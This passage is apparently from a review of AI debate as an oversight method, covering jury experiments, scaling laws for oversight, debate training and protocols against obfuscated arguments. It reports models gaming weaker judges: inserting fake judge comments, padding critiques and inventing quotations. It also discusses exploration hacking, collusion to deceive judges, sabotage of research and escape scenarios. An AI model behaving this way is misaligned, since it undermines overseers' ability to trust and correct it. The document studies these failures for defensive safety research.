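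Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. They also predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. Carro and colleagues tested the idea by sorting 216 of their human judges into groups of three who had read the same debate. The judges had never met, and the researchers combined their votes only in the analysis. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

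Both gains are significant and larger than the gain for individuals, but much of the difference follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. Among the 216 people, 43 changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points. If each judge is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is lower than *p* when *p* is below one-half and higher when *p* is above it. A rise from 45% to 58% for individuals would therefore become a rise from 43% to 62% for groups, almost exactly the observed result. Weighting votes by confidence increased the gain by two groups out of 72.

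Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. In a separate experiment, people who discussed a debate for three to ten minutes after reading it were right 63.0% of the time before the conversation and 62.2% afterwards, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who deliberated with two model judges did not improve significantly either.

Panels of models gained even less. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a simple vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted vote, but neither change was significant. Panels of seven did no better. Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

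These percentages are weak evidence of how accurate a jury of models would be in real use, because Carro and colleagues gave every judge a true or a false belief, and the false belief had the majority in half of the panels. Those panels were nearly always wrong and the others nearly always right, so the average had to be close to 50%. The experiment is a better test of whether a panel can overcome an error that most of its members share, and panels of identical models could not.

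Mixed panels, with seven members drawn from five different models, did better. The debate lowered their accuracy from 61% to 58%, but deliberation then raised it to 64%, a net gain of 3 points. Members in the minority gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time, whereas in panels of identical models they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The mixed panels' members were also assigned different personalities, so their better results can't be credited to the mix of models alone.

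Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement, so they measured how well juries do on average. Voudouris and colleagues focus more on the worst case, in which a debater looks for claims that a particular jury gets wrong. No experiment described here tests a jury against such a debater.

### Judges much weaker than the debaters

As models improve, the gap between them and their judges may widen. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the effect with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a particular task is *E*_G and that of the model trying to defeat it is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

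1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. Each model also has a rating for general ability, and Engels and colleagues measured how skill in each task rises with that rating.

In debate, more generally capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at misleading the judge. This is probably because the same model argued both sides, so a stronger debater also faced a stronger opponent. The pattern appeared on three of four question sets. On the other, neither judges nor debaters improved much. A user with a fixed budget therefore has reason to spend more on the judge before paying for stronger debaters.

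Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step must succeed. Three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

| Task | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
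| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting a hidden fault planted in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. The tasks differ in their rules and in the chance of succeeding by luck, so the table does not show that debate is five times as safe as inspecting code. Even the best rate means failure almost half the time. That rate also depends on the debaters really opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

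A smaller gap in ability or knowledge between judge and debaters does not always make debate more useful. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and the small models too weak to follow them. Yet human judges, who presumably knew the least relative to the debaters, gained the most. The researchers did not vary the gap directly and call their explanation tentative.

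### Matching the judge to the question

For a factual question that a strong model may be able to answer alone, the user should first test the model as a judge without debate. If it is already right 85% of the time, debate raises its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than about 5.7 times the share of right answers it abandons. Counting how many wrong verdicts are corrected and how many right ones are lost on questions with known answers is more useful for choosing a judge than looking at a model's general reputation or ranking.

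When people judge, the best-supported arrangement is for several of them to read the debate separately, state their confidence and vote without discussion. Half should read the arguments in the opposite order. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a session took about 11 minutes, so three judges would spend a little over half an hour in total on each question. If they are split or unsure, the question should count as unresolved, because low-confidence verdicts were often wrong. If the panel consists of models, they should come from different developers, since copies of one model mostly make the same errors.

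All of these experiments used lay judges and short questions about facts or detective stories. In research, the judge is usually a specialist, who starts with more knowledge and often firmer opinions. A specialist may gain less from a debate than the lay judges did, and has more correct answers that the debate could overturn. A laboratory that plans to use its own staff as judges should therefore record their verdicts before and after they read the arguments.

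## Training models on the judge's verdict

Training a model on a judge's verdicts is riskier than acting on a single verdict, because the judge's mistakes affect what the model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more common. When the reward comes from the judge's verdict, these include the kinds of attempt the judge wrongly accepts.

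Reward hacking means earning reward through flaws in the scoring instead of by doing the task better. When the reward is a judge's verdict, reward hacking means that the model has learned through training to routinely exploit the judge.

An invented example shows how a rare error can take over. At first, 60% of a model's solutions are right, 39% contain an ordinary mistake, and 1% contain a mistake and a confident phrase that always makes the judge accept the solution. The judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 20% of those with an ordinary mistake. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

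| Rounds of training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions with the phrase | Solutions the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 91% |
| 40 | 47% | 53% | 95% |

Real training is messier, but accuracy typically rises and then falls while the reward keeps going up. A developer who sees only the reward would think the training was going well throughout.

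### A critic during training

Debate might protect the reward from such tricks, because a critic that gets more reward when the judge rejects an answer has a reason to expose them. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. The 2024 experiments on weak judges, which Kenton also led, involved no training.

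The model in training belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The model first acted as proposer, writing a solution with a final answer, and then as critic, writing a critique of that solution. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Each role's score was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated the model on its scores in both roles.

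The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the model for matching the true answer.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
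|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge's verdicts with true answers raised the peak by 4.67 points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap (2.11/4.67). This share is uncertain because the result for true answers comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%.

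More importantly, the judge remained reliable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well its verdicts matched the truth, with 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. Without a critic, this score fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy soon peaked and declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

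For tasks with no known answers, this matters more than two points of peak accuracy. Training without a critic reached 72.6% only at its best point, and finding that point required an answer key. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop and could easily end up with a much worse model, whereas stopping late did little harm when training included a critic.

Without a critic, the proposer learned crude tricks. It inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues also found signs that learning to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. This is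 probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

### How the critic exploits the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew steadily longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy also collapsed in these runs. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

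All three limits kept training stable, but they may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The flaw in a long proof might take 400 words to explain, and a judge who reads only 100 might not follow it. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, so developers have to find suitable restrictions before the method helps.

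Even with a limit, the critiques disappointed the researchers. Some exposed skipped steps or unjustified claims. Others quibbled over the problem's wording, such as whether it allowed complex numbers, and some used capital letters to demand a rejection. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely confirmed them, because it earned reward only from votes against the proposer.

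Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic almost always objects, because only the proposer's first answer is used and the critic's job is to challenge it. But this is a serious drawback for a user who wants a critic to check answers, because the critic's objections are weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

The judge also limits what a critic can achieve. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so fairly well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could recognise errors but had difficulty convincing the judge of them.

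More debate helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then stayed reliable longest when the proposer could reply to the critique, and deteriorated fastest with no critic. Allowing a reply brought the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and one critique. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. Results with the weak judge improved even though critics often invented quotations from the solution.

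### Why other experiments found something different

An earlier success came in a setting that was much easier for the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters improved, but it did not rise when consultants were trained to persuade the same judge. The experimenters assigned the answers to defend, so the study did not test whether a model learned to give better answers.

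Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy also rose in that work, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

A model can improve even as its judge becomes less accurate. Training depends on whether right answers are rewarded more than wrong ones, and this can remain true when the judge is harsh. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a misleading critic lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. If 80% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 82% to 50%. But the judge still accepts right answers at four times the rate of wrong ones, so training still rewards the proposer for solving the problem.

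Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an easier set. Their model, Qwen3-30B, could solve most of it before training, and their judge could already assess most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

This explanation is plausible. If nearly all solutions are right, a critic seldom has a real error to find and can win only by inventing one. If the judge already recognises most errors, the critic has little to add, which fits the condition that Elasky and colleagues proposed for untrained debaters. But the two studies also used different models, judges and training methods, and no experiment has changed these one at a time. The contrast is also smaller than the headline results suggest, because the DeepMind critic also exploited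 its judge until the researchers restricted it.

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-N selection as a substitute for training. A model writes *N* solutions, and the experimenters keep the one the judge rates highest. Increasing *N* selects more strongly for what the judge rates highly, much as more training does, but leaves the model unchanged. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and weaker open-weight models judged. For each of 28 questions, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question.

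Without a critic, choosing from more solutions to programming problems raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this fall. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Extra thinking by the proposer did not explain the gains on programming problems and puzzles, but it helped more than debate did on the Lean proofs.

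Selecting the most effective critiques barely improved the proposer's accuracy overall. A critic that simply followed its instructions worked about as well as one the experimenters had optimised to win. If that also holds in real training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid much of the problem of critics learning to exploit the judge.

But Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that a fixed critic was no better than none. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions applies only mild pressure, whereas a long training run gives the proposer more opportunity to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Gould and colleagues say their own results do not settle the matter, because they tested few questions and their estimates were noisy at high levels of selection.

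One of their programming problems shows that a judge may reward a critique based on a wrong calculation. A walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and steps at random to a neighbouring point until it has visited all three. The expected number of steps is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The proposer's program was wrong because its formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error in this case, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, which was also wrong, and called this a decisive counterexample, and the judge lowered the chance to zero.

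### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The AI would work for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and send back a research paper, after which the company would reset the data centre. The argument rests on four claims:

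1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The last claim depends on how many wrong actions sabotage takes and how many actions the AI takes in each run. Suppose, with invented figures, that sabotage takes 20 wrong actions and the AI takes 1,000 actions per run. An error rate of 2% would then produce 20 wrong actions on average, so the rate would have to be well below that. The sketch assumes the worst case, in which the AI chooses its errors to do the most damage.

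The DeepMind experiment bears mainly on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues played proposers and critics from different points in training against each other. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the proposer about 40%, with no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. That suggests neither side could easily gain from a small change in strategy, but the claim requires that neither could gain much from any other strategy.

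A model might also avoid its best arguments on purpose, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Kenton and colleagues tested a milder, related problem by instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as usual. But a model that follows a bad instruction until the rewards change its behaviour is much easier to correct than one that hides what it can do. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that training would not help if the models were misaligned enough from the start to cooperate against the judge.

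The experiments provide little support for the second claim. Even the model trained with a critic got a quarter of the new problems wrong, and in the sketch every wrong answer counts, whether it comes from dishonesty or lack of skill. The claim also requires a proof that honest answers are the best strategy, and evidence that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, have no large systematic errors. The training experiments compared model judges with answer keys. They tested neither how well those judges imitate people nor the sketch's own debate format, in which one side breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on that format in *When Debate Fails*, but their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and barely learned.

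No experiment here tests the third or fourth claim, which concern an AI working in a company. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases for AI alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers often use one to justify a system that already exists. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it sets requirements for training and use in advance. A developer could therefore use it now as a list of what to test, well before it could justify relying on a trained model.

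## Dividing a long argument into steps a judge can check

A judge who cannot assess a thousand-page proof as a whole may still be able to check one line of it. Debate could use this if the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim. Theorists have proved that honest debaters can win this way under certain conditions, and the safety case of Buhl and colleagues depends on a result of this kind. But many ordinary arguments don't meet those conditions.

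*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how debate can narrow a dispute, using the example of a large change to a program. One model wrote the code, and a second model reviewing it claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number.

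### Finding one false number among 64

Irving and colleagues explain the method with a count of prime numbers. In a small version of their example, one debater, Alice, claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. The other debater, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and so on.

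| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 11 + 8 = 19 | 11 + 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 2 | 57–64 |
| 4 | 57–64 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 5 | 57–60 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 6 | 57–58 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 | 57 |

After six rounds, the only question left is whether 57 is prime. It equals 3 × 19, so Alice loses. The judge has checked six additions and one number instead of testing all 64 numbers. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds.

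Bob's task is much harder than the judge's. He must know in every round which half is wrong, and if he picks a correct half, Alice can defend it honestly and win.

### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a judge can solve alone form the class P. If a model supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, as with a completed sudoku, the judge can decide every problem in the class NP.

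The judge can decide still harder problems when a second model may object to the solution, and harder ones again with each additional round of replies. When the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

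The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the question has a precise definition. No real debate meets these assumptions, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy.

Under similar assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice write down the result of every step of a computation. Bob then points to one step, and the judge reads only Bob's pointer, that step and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* elementary steps, this comes to at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. They also proved that the judge can decide anything debate can decide by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. In theory, then, the judge's time is less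 of an obstacle than Bob's ability to find the flaw.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this requirement was often not met in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument without knowing the answer.

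The researchers first dealt with simpler tricks. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers introduced structured rounds in which each side had to state claims and objections. They added cross-examination because debaters also changed the meaning of their earlier statements. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to a statement had to say what it meant, so the debater could not change its meaning later.

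The remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they believed that a debater could build one for every physics question they had studied.

In their recipe, a debater defending a false claim *F* picks a related statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, as far as anyone in the debate can tell. The debater then asserts that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, but knowing that *F* is false does not help the opponent tell which. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, and after ten levels the argument has 1,024 parts, only one of them false.

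Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10/1,000 = 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 500 steps for an even chance. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half does not help if Bob has to guess which half has the flaw, because the probability that he guesses correctly at all ten levels is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because some of those arguments are right. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments, which already contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. On the smallest claims, the debaters' estimates were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a small point of physics, and few lay judges could be that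 sure.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number has no factors below some number *X* and none above *X*. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim was false would be able to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, since the honest debater can explain that factoring is hard, but they found no similar way to expose the dishonest arguments in the physics debates.

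The evidence from these debates is informal. Barnes and Christiano gave no success rates, and Barnes later said they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The debates show that people can produce such arguments on ordinary technical questions, but not how often models would do so. Buhl and colleagues still regard the problem as the main reason debate training might not give the intended result, and Shah and colleagues list it as unsolved.

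Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only when many parts are wrong.

### Searching every step: doubly-efficient debate

If Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob can read every step instead of guessing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) turned this into a protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice lists all the steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If human judgements are consistent, one check or a small fixed number is enough, however long the argument is.

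"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win without doing much more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The 2018 result did not guarantee this for the debater.

The main condition is that a person could in principle check Alice's argument from beginning to end. This may be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have a short argument that another model can follow, while the version people can follow is too long to write down. Bob must also predict human judgements accurately enough to recognise a bad step.

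The protocol also has a version for cases where human judgements vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice might exclude a study and predict that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction.

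This version needs a limit on how fast small errors add up. If no estimate for any step is off by more than *e*, the probability of the final answer must not change by more than *K* × *e*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² and not with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even for *K* = 1. The version that the researchers checked with the proof checker Lean uses different constants, and proofs of this kind often call for far more judgements than are needed in practice.

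### When a few checks are enough

The other solution is to use arguments that can tolerate some errors. Theorists call such an argument stable and measure its stability with a number *ρ* (rho). Suppose each part of the argument has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. A low *ρ* means the conclusion does not depend heavily on any single part.

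Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 published studies of a drug are sound and support its use, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be unsound or fail to support the drug's use, leaving at most 49, which is not a majority. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore exposes a false claim at least 17/66 of the time, or about one time in four, and *ρ* is about 4.

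If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one bad study among those 50 would overturn the majority. This argument has a *ρ* of 50 and is unstable. A proof in which every step must be right is the extreme case, since its *ρ* equals its number of steps.

| Argument | Fewest wrong parts if the conclusion is false | *ρ* | Chance that ten random checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
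| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 of 66 | about 4 | 96% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 of 50 | 50 | 20% |
| Proof with 1,000 steps | 1 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

These chances assume that the judge recognises a bad study when reading it. If all 66 studies share a flaw that the judge cannot see, the judge will miss it even after checking every study.

### Betting on where the flaw is: prover-estimator debate

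In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. That part becomes the next claim to divide, and after a fixed number of levels the judge decides whether the last small claim is true. Between levels, a simple calculation checks whether Bob's new estimates agree with his earlier ones.

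This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that the claim is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the part is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

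Bob could use the same figures against a true claim that needs all ten parts. Every part would be true, so Alice would gain 0.1 whichever she picked. With 1,000 parts, Bob could give each a 99.9% chance, and Alice would gain only 0.001. When an argument is unstable, Bob can therefore lie about the whole claim and lose little. In a stable argument with *ρ* = 4, he would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some part. The protocol also makes the stakes *ρ* times larger at each level, so that Bob loses more when Alice catches him than he gained earlier.

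Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Alice earns a guaranteed average reward in this game, whatever Bob does, if she answers honestly, can answer every part, and has a stable argument. They also proved that if she often answers wrongly, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that amount. Bob's strategy takes more computation than Alice's, but only by a limited factor. So if training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct on nearly all questions.

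The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so it does not make any single verdict reliable. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. The procedure that constructs the strategy needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. The bound on Bob's work also grows eightfold with each additional part in a division, and for ten parts this factor alone is about a billion. Alice would therefore have to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.

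The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later joined as authors. The *ρ* used here follows the corrected definition, published in July 2026.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates *ρ* from the structure of the division, and if *ρ* exceeds a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, with a higher probability for parts on which the conclusion depends more. In the drug example, he would pick one of the 66 studies with equal probability. Alice then divides that part, and after *d* levels the judge checks one small claim.

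If Alice's original answer is wrong, one such debate exposes her with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. Suppose each claim has 99 parts, there are three levels (*d* = 3) and *ρ* is 4. The full argument then contains 99³ = 970,299 small claims. A single debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³ = 1/64, and about 190 debates catch it 95% of the time. The judge would check about 190 small claims instead of almost a million. If *ρ* were 50, the same confidence would take about 374,000 debates.

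The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Bob can follow the same rule against any opponent, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. An honest Alice always wins if she has a stable argument and can answer all its parts, provided the judge makes no mistakes about the small claims.

An honest Alice also loses if her only argument for a true claim is fragile. A rejection therefore means that Alice did not establish the claim, which may still be true.

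Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Bob and the judge together need on the order of *ρ*ᵈ human judgements to find a false part, even if Bob is honest and can see how the whole argument divides. This limit assumes that the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. A better protocol would need further knowledge of how people judge, and Li and colleagues leave open what that might be.

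When an argument is stable, Bob only has to calculate a number and pick a part at random, which an ordinary program could do. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and studies what a judge can verify by questioning one model. Li and colleagues describe one of the conditions for that method as a special case of their own stability condition. If an argument is stable enough, random spot checks may achieve most of what debate was meant to achieve.

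### Which technical questions divide this way

Mathematical proofs divide easily into steps, but they are extremely unstable because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Spot checks are therefore of little use, and a person or program has to check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write the mathematical parts in Lean, so that a program can check them, and use prover-estimator debate only for less precise claims.

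Software falls between the two. One bad line can break a program, so an argument that every line is right is fragile. An argument based on many overlapping tests can be much more stable, because it does not depend on any one test. The tests still have to cover the behaviour that matters, and the debaters may disagree about that.

Empirical conclusions often rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Engineers investigating a bridge collapse might have a metal sample, traffic records and several witness accounts, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that following a single line of dispute suits such cases poorly, because refuting one weak clue should not settle the question. They proposed that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the other side has overstated it. This works well when the pieces combine by a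 simple rule such as addition or a majority vote, but it is unclear whether it works in general.

The pieces of evidence may also be related, for example if the witnesses talked to one another. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) question whether a human judge could tell if pieces of evidence are independent. The corrected definition of stability allows for related errors, but the debaters and the judge still have to agree on how the pieces bear on the conclusion.

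Simulations that involve chance, such as epidemic models, raise another problem, which Irving and colleagues point out but leave open. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. The judge could check any single step and find nothing wrong.

Some expert knowledge does not divide into steps. A physicist who has solved many problems may sense that one approach to a new problem will turn out messy. Barnes thinks that debate probably works badly for this kind of knowledge, which comes from patterns in past cases. A model that has learned from a very large number of examples may have a lot of this knowledge.

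### What nobody has tested

All these theorems are conditional, and the papers that prove them contain no experiments with people or language models. The main unknown is how often true answers to real technical questions have stable arguments. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original account of obfuscated arguments. She also suggested that the debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but nobody has tried this.

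Only one small trial has tested this method on language models. Guan and Hou trained small models on reading questions, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. The small models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training. They may be right, but models of that size may also be unable to divide an argument sensibly, and no one has repeated the test with a leading model.

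Irving wrote in the same exchange that experiments since the original study had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes argued for testing whether well-trained judges who study each case closely reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case, proposed a test in which the judge must decide whether a textbook's proof uses a certain theorem, but only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what a stable argument for that would look like.

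## What scientific questions need that a general debate format lacks

The protocols in the previous section all end with a judge ruling on one small claim. In an empirical science, that claim is often a fact about the world, such as how many patients dropped out of a trial, and perhaps nobody in the debate has the records. An argument against using general debate formats for scientific questions starts from this difficulty:

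1. A verdict can be no better than what the judge can check.
2. Scientific claims rest on data, methods and conventions that lie outside the transcript.
3. A general format prescribes turns and sides, but it does not require sources, error estimates, rival explanations or a test that would refute the claim.
4. A debate can therefore follow every rule and end in a confident verdict although nobody examined what the claim rests on.

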